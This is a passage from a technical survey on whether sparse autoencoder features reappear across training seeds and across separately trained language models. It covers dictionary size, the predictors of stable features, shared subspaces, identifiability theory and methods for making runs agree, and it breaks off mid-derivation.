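### The effect of dictionary size is less clear

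When Paulo and Belrose gave their SAEs more features and held the other settings fixed, the overlap between seeds shrank. They conclude that SAEs seem to diverge as they get larger. The later results are more mixed. These are the stable and unstable shares for a selection of the TopK SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*:

| Network and layer | Stable, 16,384 features | Stable, 65,536 features | Unstable, 16,384 features | Unstable, 65,536 features |
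| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 33.9% | 38.7% | 21.9% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48.4% | 43.3% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 4 | 42.1% | 63.4% | 13.6% | 4.9% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 7 | 51.3% | 31.6% | 6.2% | 46.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 68.1% | 50.9% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

On Gemma, larger dictionaries had a smaller share of stable features at all three layers tested, as Paulo and Belrose would predict. On the early layers of GPT-2 and Pythia, larger dictionaries had a larger stable share. The 46.8% for Pythia's layer 7 is very different from every other entry and may reflect a training problem at that size, but the shares alone aren't enough to tell.

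SAEs trained on larger networks don't always agree less across runs. The Llama SAEs overlapped much less than those on smaller models, even when Paulo and Belrose held the ratio of features to activation entries constant. But at each dictionary size, every layer of Gemma 2 2B had a larger share of stable features than any layer of GPT-2 small, which is less than a tenth of its size.

The share of features that reappear also depends on the layer. In GPT-2, the share of unstable features fell from 21.9% at layer 4 to 3.1% at layer 10, and in Gemma it also fell with depth. Paulo and Belrose found lower overlap in the early layers and the last one, with little change in between. A recurrence rate measured at one layer of one network is therefore a poor guide to the rate elsewhere.

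### Which features come back?

Features that fire more often are somewhat more likely to reappear. In the 96 SAEs on GPT-2, stable features fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Stable features were also more likely to fire very strongly.

This difference in averages does little to predict whether a particular feature will reappear. Lim and colleagues measured how well various statistics separate stable features from unstable ones using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen stable feature ranks above a randomly chosen unstable one. Firing frequency scored 0.610 on Pythia 70M, where random guessing would score 0.5. Paulo and Belrose's data show why frequency is a poor predictor. Their most frequent features returned in all eight other runs and their rarest in none, but in between, many orphans fired more often than features that always returned.

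Crowding, the average similarity between a feature's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE, was a much better predictor. It scored 0.816 by itself, and a combination of six statistics scored 0.869. Crowded features reappeared more often than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought every run would be forced to find an isolated direction.

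In a crowded region, a feature could count as reappearing just because an unrelated feature lay nearby, so Lim and colleagues compared when the matched features fired. The median correlation between a stable feature's activations and those of its match was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. The correlation was highest, at 0.95, for the most crowded features. So in these SAEs, unlike in some of the vision SAEs discussed earlier, features that matched in direction usually behaved similarly too.

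All six statistics come from a single trained SAE, so they can be used to estimate which of its features would survive retraining without retraining it. A predictor fitted on Pythia 70M scored 0.846 on Pythia 160M. It scored 0.772 on GPT-2 small after its inputs were rescaled, compared with 0.823 for a predictor fitted directly on GPT-2. Without rescaling, it scored 0.414 on GPT-2, which is worse than guessing.

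### Spelling patterns and phrases

Stable and unstable features also tend to respond to different things. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* used a language model to write short explanations of what makes each feature fire. The explanations of unstable features were typically about spelling, such as the letters "wr" at the start of a word. The stable features included one for expressions of purpose such as "so as to", one for reflexive pronouns, and one for technical terms about servers and connections.

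The paper then counted words in the explanations, excluding explanations that poorly predicted when their feature fired. "Substring" appeared in 38.9% of the explanations for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones. "Phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. Given 100 labelled explanations, but not the meaning of the two labels, GPT-5 classified another 100 with 88% accuracy.

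This is only a tendency, since one in nine explanations of stable features also mentions a substring. It is also based on explanations written by a language model, which may describe some kinds of pattern more easily than others.

### Removing unstable features does little damage

If unstable features contributed much to an SAE's reconstructions, its usefulness would depend heavily on the seed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tested this by setting randomly chosen features to zero and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Because unstable features fire less often, the test removed four of them for every stable one. Based on the average frequencies above, four unstable features together fire about 1.6 times as often as one stable feature, which more than makes up for the difference.

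Even so, removing unstable features barely changed the explained variance, while removing a quarter as many stable features reduced it considerably. The researchers also fed the damaged reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the next token. Removing stable features again worsened its predictions much more.

This is reassuring for somebody who wants an SAE to summarise what a layer does on ordinary text, but less so for somebody who wants to use one particular feature as a detector. The test removes random groups of features and averages over all kinds of text, so an individual unstable feature could still be important on the few tokens where it fires.

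### Orphans often have clear meanings

Paulo and Belrose tested whether orphans are meaningless, in which case researchers could discard them by inspection. They had a language model explain each feature and then use the explanation to predict which of 200 passages made the feature fire. Half of the passages did, so guessing would score 0.5. The average over all features was 0.72.

Features that returned in more runs had higher scores on average, but many orphans also scored well. One fired on definite articles and other words common in legal and formal language, and its explanation scored 0.91. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.27 and fired on punctuation and short connecting words.

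In the GPT-2 study, a perfect explanation score was 4.5 times as common among stable features as among unstable ones. But a high score does not show that a feature is stable, because SAEs trained on the randomly initialised GPT-2 also produced high-scoring features, and hardly any of them reappeared with a new seed.

A clear explanation of a feature is weak evidence that it will reappear when the autoencoder is retrained. If an SAE has no feature for some concept, that is also weak evidence that the network doesn't represent the concept, because a run with another seed might have found it.

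### The same score from different dictionaries

Researchers usually judge an SAE by summary scores such as reconstruction error, which can be almost identical across seeds even when the features differ.

Braun and colleagues trained "end-to-end" SAEs as well as ordinary ones. An end-to-end SAE is trained to keep the network's final predictions the same when its output replaces the real activations, and its loss doesn't measure how well it reconstructs the activations at its own layer. Two end-to-end SAEs with different seeds learned quite different features, which suggests that many sets of features can produce the same predictions. When the SAEs were also trained to reproduce the activations in later layers, the features became similar across seeds again.

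*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured how much the scores themselves vary. Chanin first ran the SAEBench tests five times on one SAE, changing only the random choices made during the evaluation. Most scores hardly changed. The score for automatic explanations, for example, averaged 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. But one test, which removes 50 features at a time to see whether they affect only the intended concept, averaged 0.094, with a standard deviation of 0.021. Two SAEs would have to differ by about 0.08 on that test, nearly as much as the average score itself, for the difference to be meaningful.

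He then trained four variants of one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, with three seeds each, and split the variation in every score into the parts due to the variant, the training seed, and fluctuations during training.

| Score | Due to variant | Due to training seed | Due to fluctuations in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstruction error | 39% | under 1% | 61% |
| Automatic explanations | 16% | 11% | 72% |
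| Best single feature for classifying text | 5% | 71% | 24% |

The four variants ranked in the same order by reconstruction error with all three seeds. On the last score in the table, a different variant scored best with each seed. This could be chance, since three random picks from four options would all differ 38% of the time, but it is consistent with the large share of variation that comes from the seed. The variants were very similar by design, and the seed's share would be smaller among SAEs that differed more.

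The contrast between the first and last rows matters for anyone who studies individual features. Chanin's results show that a score for the whole SAE can be steady while a score that depends on one feature varies with the seed. Tests of whether a feature detects a knight on f3 also depend on one feature. Chanin did not compare the dictionaries directly, so his results don't show how many features changed.

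### What this means for chess and Othello

The recurrence rates in this section all come from language models and may not apply to networks that play board games. Outside language, *PhysSAE* trained three SAEs from different seeds on each of its physics networks and found an average similarity of about 0.35 between matched features. That is lower agreement than in most of the language-model results, although average similarity and the percentage of matched features are different measures.

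Lim and colleagues' SAE on Pythia 70M is the closest comparison in size for ChessGPT and OthelloGPT. It takes activation vectors with 512 entries and has 8,192 features, the same as the larger of the SAEs that Karvonen, Wright and colleagues trained on the two game networks. Its 64% at $k = 64$ is reasonable only as a starting guess. Chess and Othello have a small, fixed set of squares and pieces, so every run might learn the same obvious features. But the pieces can be combined in a great many ways, and different runs might learn different combinations.

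Board games would also allow a more precise test than ordinary text. Researchers could train several SAEs on ChessGPT, separate the features that reappear from those that don't (the orphans), and compute the F1 of both groups for every board state property. If the orphans scored as well as the shared features, failing to reappear would not be a reason to distrust a feature.

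## Why do training runs disagree, and can they be made to agree?

The simplest explanation is that training runs stop at different local optima, which are settings of the weights that no small change improves. Paulo and Belrose point out that an SAE's loss has many local optima because it is non-convex. If the loss were convex, averaging the weights of two equally good SAEs would give a third at least as good. But averaging an SAE with a shuffled copy of itself blends each feature with an unrelated one, and the result reconstructs badly.

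Non-convexity makes disagreement between runs possible but doesn't predict how much there will be. Two SAEs can be different optima and still have identical features, just in a different order, and Paulo and Belrose admit that one might have expected more overlap than they found. About half the features in the GPT-2 SAEs returned in nearly every run, even though all of them came from the same non-convex loss. Reconstruction error barely differs between seeds, so it doesn't seem that some runs get stuck in poor optima. The loss seems to have many solutions that are about equally good and contain partly different features.

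(Paulo and Belrose doubt that feature absorption is the main cause, because longer training makes absorption worse but improves agreement.)

### Dividing the same concepts differently

A dictionary can describe the same things at different levels of detail. Bricken and colleagues found an example of feature splitting, in which a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three in a larger SAE, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. Leask and colleagues describe a second effect, in which features merge. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and needs two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE can learn a feature for each of the nine combinations and needs only one, so its code is sparser.

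Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes, but the same effect could make two runs with different seeds learn different features. In an invented example, each run has room for eight features. Run A learns "red circle", "red square" and "red triangle", plus "blue", "green" and the three shapes. Run B learns "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle", plus "red", "green" and the three shapes. Both can rebuild all nine coloured shapes, and if the colours are equally common, both use 1.67 active features on average, so the runs have the same reconstruction error and sparsity.

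The usual matching threshold can hide this kind of disagreement. If colours and shapes are perpendicular directions of equal strength, "red circle" has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with "red". The nearest-neighbour rule would therefore count all eight features as shared at a threshold of 0.7, but only four at 0.75.

Leask and colleagues moved features from one SAE into another, which they call stitching, to test whether larger SAEs capture information that smaller ones miss. If adding a feature lowers the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, the smaller SAE lacked that information. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented it, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. They found both kinds of feature. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE with 768 features, including one for the phrase "make sure". On inputs where that feature fired, reconstruction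 error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs for the smaller SAE and 0.29 higher for the larger one.

They also trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of a 49,152-feature SAE to see whether its features were combinations of simpler ones. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini could pick the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variation in the decoder vectors.

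In *Position*, the preprint of their paper on feature consistency, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) tested how SAE size affects agreement between seeds. They generated artificial activations from known features and scored SAEs by the average similarity of features under the best one-to-one pairing. With 80 true features and 160 SAE features, the SAEs scored 0.95 against the true features but only 0.77 against each other, because several SAE features could adequately represent each true feature and different runs learned different ones. With 800 true features and only 80 SAE features, the scores fell to 0.75 and 0.60.

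Real networks may contain both situations, because SAEs don't give every concept an equal share of the dictionary. When Song and colleagues made some groups of features more common than others, a group's share of the dictionary grew roughly in proportion to its frequency to the power 1.4. In their setting with ten groups of 80 features, this gives the most common group about 38 of the 80 places and the rarest between one and two. Different runs can easily fill the few places left for rare groups with different features.

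### Describing the same plane with different vectors

Two runs can also disagree even if neither misses or splits a feature. Suppose part of an activation lies in a plane, where run A has features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and run B has features at 60, 180 and 300. Any point in the plane lies between two neighbouring features of each run, so each run can reconstruct it by adding non-negative multiples of at most two features. Yet the highest cosine similarity between a feature in A and one in B is $\cos 60^\circ = 0.5$, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7.

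A square on an Othello board could produce this geometry. Its three states are mutually exclusive, and if they are equally common and the network represents them symmetrically, their directions around the average lie 120 degrees apart:

| Run A | | Run B | |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | mine | 60° | occupied |
| 120° | yours | 180° | not mine |
| 240° | empty | 300° | not yours |

Both sets make sense to a human, and either can be worked out from the other. For example, a square is mine if it is occupied and not yours.

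For the three states themselves, run A needs one active feature and run B needs two. An L1 penalty would be twice as high for run B, so it would favour run A's solution. A TopK SAE with two active features available for the square can reconstruct it perfectly with either solution, so its loss is the same for both. This may partly explain why ReLU SAEs agree more across seeds and why raising $k$ lowers agreement.

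These two runs would get a perfect PW-MCC score, because "mine" and "not mine" point in exactly opposite directions and PW-MCC ignores the sign of each cosine.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extend this account from flat planes to curved shapes, or manifolds. They found that activations for the days of the week form a ring in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. An SAE can represent such a ring with a few features that span the space around it, or with many features that each cover a short stretch. Different runs could divide the ring at different points, which Bhalla and colleagues argue would make features look unstable.

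They also trained SAEs on artificial mixtures of known shapes. With very few active features, an SAE broke each shape into fragments. With about four, a compact group of features covered each shape, and with more, many redundant features fired at once. This redundancy allows more variation between runs, which again fits the lower agreement at high $k$.

### Do real runs share a subspace?

If unstable features are different ways of describing the same region, they should lie in that region in every run, even though the individual vectors differ. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tests this on its 96 GPT-2 SAEs.

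It first measures how many dimensions the features occupy. If $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are the singular values of a set of decoder vectors, which measure how far the set extends in each of its main directions, the effective rank is

$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

This measure is 1 if all the vectors lie along one line and 768 if they spread equally across all 768 dimensions of the residual stream. For equal numbers of features, it was about 498 for unstable features and 621 for stable ones. Unstable features are therefore concentrated in fewer dimensions, but still far more than the two in the Othello example.

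The main directions of the unstable features in one SAE captured nearly as much of the unstable features in another SAE as that SAE's own main directions did. A linear classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their decoder vectors in one run also worked about equally well in other runs, with an F1 of roughly 0.7. The region that unstable features occupy is thus much more repeatable across runs than the features themselves.

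The paper then tests SAEs on synthetic data whose true features are known. The data has 100 features in 32 dimensions. Of these features, 80 point in general directions and the other 20 lie in a single plane. Each activation is the sum of eight features. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 features almost perfectly, but the features they learned for the other 20 reappeared across runs only about 25% of the time. The subspaces they learned for those 20 were still more similar across runs than would be expected by chance.

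Rotation within the plane probably doesn't explain all of this. If each run placed three evenly spaced features at a random angle, a feature's nearest counterpart would be between 0 and 60 degrees away. A cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 allows 46 degrees, so about 76% would match. The actual rate was 25%, which suggests that the SAEs also mixed the plane with other directions or gave it very few features. Two arbitrary sets of vectors would almost never match in a region with hundreds of dimensions, so the explanation works better for GPT-2 than for the toy model.

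Of the explanations here, the shared-subspace account has the best direct evidence, but that evidence doesn't show that every unstable feature arises this way, as the paper acknowledges. Some of the paper's unstable features may be rare ones that one run learned and another didn't.

### When does theory guarantee agreement?

A dictionary is identifiable if the data allow only one answer, apart from the order and scaling of its features. Song and colleagues adapt an existing theorem to show when this holds. The main requirement is the spark condition. For any two codes $f$ and $f'$ with at most $k$ non-zero entries, and a dictionary $A$,

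$$Af = Af' \;\Rightarrow\; f = f'$$

Two different $k$-sparse codes must never produce the same activation. This holds exactly when any $2k$ features are linearly independent, which is impossible if $2k$ exceeds the number of dimensions.

By the theorem, some set of $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ sparse codes is then enough to determine a dictionary of $m$ features. If two dictionaries satisfy the spark condition and both reconstruct the corresponding activations exactly from $k$-sparse codes, they contain the same features.

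These assumptions are demanding. For 16 features and $k = 3$, the formula gives 940,800 codes. For an SAE with 8,192 features and $k = 64$, it gives about $10^{324}$. The theorem guarantees that this many are enough, but far fewer may do. Song and colleagues used only 50,000 samples in the 16-feature case, and TopK SAEs still matched the true features with a score of 0.97. But they had set $k$ to the true value and given the SAE the right number of features, and nobody knows either number for a real network. The theorem also assumes perfect reconstruction, whereas the GPT-2 SAEs with $k = 64$ leave about 11% of the variance unexplained.

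The Othello square fails the spark condition. Adding "yours" and "empty" at equal strength gives the same vector as adding "mine" at a negative strength, so two different codes produce the same activation. Song and colleagues argue that training a TopK SAE encourages the condition, because a good encoder recovers the code that the decoder used to build an activation. But SAE strengths normally can't be negative, and with non-negative codes an ideal encoder could recover every code exactly in both run A and run B while the runs still disagreed.

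Bhalla and colleagues prove a different guarantee, for subspaces. If a shape lies in a $k$-dimensional subspace spanned by exactly $k$ features, and every pair of features in the dictionary has an absolute cosine similarity below $1/(2k-1)$, then an ideal sparse code with low reconstruction error captures the shape using those $k$ features. For a plane, the limit is 1/3, and features 120 degrees apart exceed it. The theorem applies to a dictionary that already has a suitable group of features and doesn't guarantee that two runs would learn the same group.

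Theory therefore doesn't settle which type of SAE to use, and the experiments conflict. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard ReLU ones on artificial data (0.97 against 0.63 for recovering the true features) and on Pythia 160M, where TopK SAEs scored about 0.80. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, as did *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. One difference is that Song and colleagues averaged over all features, including many in their ReLU SAE that rarely fired and matched poorly. Another is that they chose each type's settings to maximise its consistency. Whether either difference explains the conflicting results is untested.

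### Rescaling the inputs changes the features

Agreement across seeds doesn't guarantee that the features are right, because the same distortion in the inputs may affect every run. An SAE's loss includes squared error, so directions in which the activations are large affect it more. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, studied this for the last step of a network, where a matrix called the readout turns activations into a score for each possible output. If the readout stretches one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error in the first adds 10,000 times as much to the loss as an equal error in the second.

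One experiment trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial activations that were built from known features and then stretched by different amounts in different directions. When the largest stretch was 100 times the smallest, the features the SAEs learned had an average similarity of 0.506 to the true ones. Undoing the stretch before training raised this to 0.913, although the stretched and unstretched activations contain the same information.

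Undoing the stretch can make recovery worse. When Xiao and Wilson built the sparse features in the stretched space instead, an SAE trained on the stretched inputs scored 0.836, while one trained on the unstretched inputs scored 0.482. Recovery was best when the training inputs had the scaling in which the features were sparse, but that scaling is unknown for a real network.

Correcting the loss recovers only part of the difference. In a third experiment, ordinary training on stretched inputs scored 0.484, reweighting the errors raised this to 0.628, and undoing the stretch throughout gave 0.818. Reweighting falls short because the encoder still receives the distorted inputs.

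These experiments measure recovery of known features rather than agreement between seeds. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* provides the link. Since unstable features contribute little to reconstruction, the paper tried giving more weight to errors in directions where activations vary little. With $r$ for the reconstruction error and $\Sigma$ for the covariance of the activations, the new loss was

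$$r^\top(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-\alpha}\, r$$

where $\alpha = 0$ gives the ordinary squared error, $\alpha = 1$ puts all directions on a nearly equal footing, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that prevents extreme weights. Raising $\alpha$ could reduce the share of unstable features, but explained variance dropped substantially.

### Ways to make runs agree

One remedy is to train several SAEs and keep what they have in common. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* pools the features of independently trained GPT-2 SAEs, removes near-duplicates, and starts a new SAE from the 16,384 features that recur most often. After brief training on about 2 million tokens, this SAE explained almost as much variance as a standard one and had far fewer unstable features. An SAE built from the rarest features did worse than a randomly initialised one given the same amount of training.

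The pooled SAE also did about as well on the SAEBench tests. Its score for automatic explanations rose from 0.818 to 0.850, and its score for classifying text with a single feature rose from 0.656 to 0.673. Scores on two tests that remove features fell slightly, from 0.269 to 0.258 and from 0.107 to 0.090. Pooling requires several training runs instead of one, and the selection can discard a real feature that most runs fail to find. The brief training also made some of the chosen features less repeatable again, which suggests that an SAE can lower its reconstruction error by moving towards less stable directions.

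*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) also combines SAEs trained from different starting weights. Its simplest method keeps every feature, including orphans found by only one run. This increases coverage but does not make the SAEs agree. The dictionary also grows with every SAE added and contains near-duplicates of every feature that recurs.

Archetypal SAEs restrict where decoder vectors can point. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, build each one as a weighted average of real activations:

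$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

The rows of $C$ are 32,000 typical activations, found by clustering the data. Each row of $W$ holds non-negative weights that add up to one, and $\Lambda$ allows a small deviation from the average. The SAE can then no longer choose arbitrary directions far from the data. These are the results for DINOv2, a vision network, with 2,000 features:

| | TopK | Relaxed archetypal |
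| --- | --- | --- |
| Average similarity between runs | 0.542 | 0.927 |
| Variance explained | 89.5% | 89.3% |
| Coherence (highest similarity within a dictionary) | 0.728 | 0.973 |
| Stable rank | 141.6 | 5.9 |

Agreement rises sharply with almost no loss in reconstruction quality, but some caution is needed with the last two rows. On the usual definition, a stable rank of 5.9 means that about 17% of the squared length of all the decoder vectors lies along a single direction, compared with 0.7% for TopK. Features that share such a large component are more alike, so the similarity expected by chance is higher.

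Some of the agreement may also come from a shared starting point, as with Gemma Scope. Fel and colleagues' published code fixes the typical activations and starts $W$ and $\Lambda$ from the same values every time. If all the seeds used the same clusters, every run began with the same dictionary.

The relaxed archetypal SAE improved object separation as well as agreement. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and tested whether each kind of object had its own feature. The relaxed archetypal SAE averaged 94% accuracy on DINOv2, compared with 81% for TopK. It is doubtful for now whether this carries over to language models. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that archetypal SAEs didn't reach competitive reconstruction on text.

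Three other methods from 2025 change the order of the features, their firing rates or the training data:

- **Ordered features.** Wang, Quach and colleagues, in *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency*, train the first few features to reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves, then a larger group, and so on. This removes much of the freedom to shuffle features, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* credits it with better consistency. In the plane example, it could also fix the angle of the first feature, unless the data were symmetrical. The cost may be like that of the related HierarchicalTopK design, which explained slightly less variance than TopK on GPT-2.
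- **Target firing frequencies.** Chen, Sheen and colleagues, in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, put features into groups, give each group a target for how often its features should fire, and adjust the encoder biases to meet it. This improves consistency, and it could keep rare features from going untrained. The risk is a poor target. A feature for a knight on f3 that has to fire more often than knights stand there must fire on something else as well.
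- **Text written by the model.** Cho, Oh and colleagues, in *FaithfulSAE*, argue that ordinary training text can be partly out of distribution for the network under study. They train the SAE on text that the network itself generated, and report better agreement across seeds. The SAE then sees little of what the network rarely writes, which could weaken it on unusual inputs.

In 2024, Marks and colleagues tried a more direct approach, training two SAEs together and pushing them to agree. Song and colleagues object that this addresses the effect of the problem but not its cause. If SAEs trained from different seeds disagree because two descriptions are equally good, making them learn the same one gives no reason to think that the network uses it.

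### Should researchers require consistency?

Song and colleagues want researchers to report consistency routinely, alongside reconstruction error and sparsity. They argue that if features change with every run, nobody can replicate a finding about one of them, and researchers must relabel the whole dictionary after each retraining. When an SAE is trained on private data, outsiders can't inspect the data to check a feature, so its recurrence across runs is one of the few signs that it is real. Steering a model or removing knowledge from it also relies on features being well defined.

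Paulo and Belrose, by contrast, see an SAE's features as one useful way to divide up activation space, rather than a list of what the network truly uses. Leask and colleagues similarly advise people to try several dictionary sizes and pick the one that suits the task. Bhalla and colleagues think the mistake is to treat single features as the unit of analysis, when a group of them may describe one shape.

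Song and colleagues reply that stability makes a useful decomposition more useful, and that a score of 0.80 shows high consistency is possible. Yet in the run with that score, about 17% of the matched pairs had a similarity below 0.58. They accept that features from a single run are fine for exploration, and ask for more than one run only for strong claims, such as those about causes or safety.

A consistency requirement also needs safeguards, because consistency alone is easy to achieve. Two SAEs with the same seed and data agree perfectly. In Fel and colleagues' comparison, the most stable method, an older technique known as convex non-negative matrix factorisation, explained only 55% of the variance. Consistency scores also depend on which features are included. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* omits features whose encoder and decoder vectors have a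 cosine similarity of 0.1 or less, to filter out collapsed ones. Li suggests reporting how many matched pairs have the same effect on the network's output, as well as how many point in similar directions. Song and colleagues themselves list agreement between subspaces as a measure to develop.

How much consistency matters depends on the claim. Either run in the plane example can be used to tell whether an Othello square is occupied, and the other run's different features are no reason to trust the answer less. But a claim that OthelloGPT represents "mine" as a basic unit, and "occupied" only as a combination, would need evidence from more than one seed, since run B would suggest the reverse.

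## Do the same features appear when the network itself is retrained?

In small language models, more than half of the features have a close counterpart in a separately trained network. Retraining the network lowers agreement only slightly more than retraining the SAE does. Showing that two networks agree because of what they learned is harder, since both also process the same text.

### Why cosine similarity no longer works

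Decoder vectors from two separately trained networks can't be compared directly, even if the networks behave identically, because their entries refer to different neurons. Suppose we copy ChessGPT, rotate its residual stream at random, and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it so that the rotation cancels out. (Normalisation layers complicate the details.) The copy predicts the same moves, but its direction for "knight on f3" is almost perpendicular to the original's. If one network has 512-dimensional activations and the other has 768-dimensional ones, the cosine similarity between their decoder vectors is undefined.

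Researchers instead correlate how strongly features fire on each token of the same text, and look for the best match:

$$\rho_i = \max_j \ \mathrm{corr}(f_i, g_j)$$

Here $f_i$ lists the strengths of feature $i$ in the first network's SAE, and $g_j$ lists those of feature $j$ in the second's. The highest of many thousands of correlations will be above zero even if the features are unrelated, so this measure needs a baseline.

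The other substitute compares how whole sets of features are arranged. After pairing each feature with a partner in the other network, researchers can check whether features that are close together in one network have partners that are close together in the other. The feature for "Monday" might be near "Tuesday" and far from "angry" in both networks, even though all three directions differ between the networks.

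### Two one-layer transformers

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found matching Arabic features in two one-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. They compared each of the 4,096 features in the first network's SAE with its best match in the second network's SAE, and the median correlation was 0.72. For the networks' individual neurons, the median was 0.46. The features for DNA sequences and Hebrew script each had a counterpart with a correlation of 0.92.

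Matched features can have similar activations but affect predictions differently. In a one-layer network, a feature's effect on each possible next token is roughly a fixed weight times the feature's strength. The two Arabic features' activations had a correlation of 0.91, but their weights had a correlation of only 0.23. The difference was larger for a pair that fired on "pone", part of a journal's name in citations. Their activation correlation was 0.98, but their weight correlation was negative.

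The "pone" features are less different than this suggests. Both strongly predict the full stop that comes next, and their other weights mostly affect tokens that were unlikely anyway. When Bricken and colleagues counted only each feature's effect on the token that followed, features that fired together usually helped to predict the same tokens.

A median of 0.72 doesn't show whether the poor matches come from the networks or from the SAEs.

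### How much of the disagreement comes from the SAE?

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) made three comparisons in *Towards Universality*, changing more of the setup each time. They started with SAEs of 24,576 features on every layer of Pythia 160M and looked for the best match to each feature over a million tokens. They first retrained only the SAEs, then used a Pythia trained from another seed, and finally used Mamba 130M, a language model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using a transformer's attention.

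| Compared with | Average best correlation |
| --- | --- |
| New SAEs on the same Pythia | 0.806 |
| SAEs on a retrained Pythia | 0.725 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random SAEs with the same size and sparsity | below about 0.2 |

Retraining the network lowers the average by 0.081, and changing the architecture lowers it by another 0.044. Retraining only the SAE leaves the average 0.194 short of a perfect match, about 70% of the shortfall for the retrained Pythia. These averages aren't strictly additive, but they suggest that the SAE causes more of the disagreement than the network does.

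Individual features also varied widely around these averages. More than a quarter of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, and over 55% had one above 0.7. For more than 60% of features, the best match in Mamba had a correlation within 0.05 of that of the best match in the retrained Pythia. Neurons matched far less well across the two architectures, with an average correlation of 0.291 against a random baseline of 0.078.

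Matches were easier to find because they could come from any layer of the other network. Each feature had about 295,000 candidates in a Pythia model and 590,000 in Mamba, which has twice as many layers, so the gap between the architectures may be slightly larger than it looks. Even so, the best match for a feature in layer $l$ of Pythia was usually around layer $2l$ of Mamba, at the same relative depth.

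The correlation also depends on the kind of feature. A feature for the phrase "more or less" had a match with a correlation of 0.830. The best match for a feature representing the concept of being had a correlation of only 0.295 and fired on "was" and the word before it. Wang and colleagues noticed that more complex features tended to have lower correlations, and that a lower correlation did not always mean the two features differed more in meaning.

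### Are the features arranged in the same way?

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired features by correlation, then compared the geometry of their decoder vectors using two measures that ignore rotation. Their paper, *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, is a retitled version of the one mentioned earlier.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between every two features in one SAE, does the same for their partners in the other, and computes the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each set of vectors to its main directions, finds the linear combinations that correlate most strongly between the two sets, and averages their correlations. For both measures, the baseline keeps the same features but shuffles which ones are paired.

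| Networks | Features | SVCCA | SVCCA, shuffled pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B | all retained pairs | 0.70 | 0.009 |
| Gemma 1 2B and its instruction-tuned version | all retained pairs | 0.84 | 0.008 |
| Pythia 70M and Pythia 160M | emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Pythia 70M and Pythia 160M | time | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B | emotions | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B | countries | 0.39 | 0.17 |

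All of these results except the one for countries are clearly above chance, but the RSA score for the first row is only 0.195. SVCCA selects the combinations that agree best, while RSA uses every distance. The features therefore share some broad structure, but the distances between individual features are only loosely similar.

The scores also cover only a selected group of features. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that fired mostly on punctuation, spaces or other tokens without much meaning, and kept only pairs that shared a word among their five strongest tokens. They also removed cases where several features had the same partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs, but only 7% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, where the SVCCA score was 0.3.

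None of these pairs isolates the effect of retraining. The Pythia models differ in size, Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 also differ in design, and the instruction-tuned Gemma started from the weights of the model it was compared with. The retrained Pythia in Wang and colleagues' study is a closer test.

### Could the shared text explain the agreement?

A random baseline shows that features match more often than chance, but it doesn't show that the matches depend on anything the networks learned. Text has its own sparse structure. For example, the word "serendipitous" is rare, and an SAE could find a feature for it in any network that keeps its tokens distinguishable.

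A toy model from Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, makes this more precise. Suppose that the input to a network is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of strengths and the columns of $D$ are directions. If the network just multiplies the input by a random matrix $W$, its activations are

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

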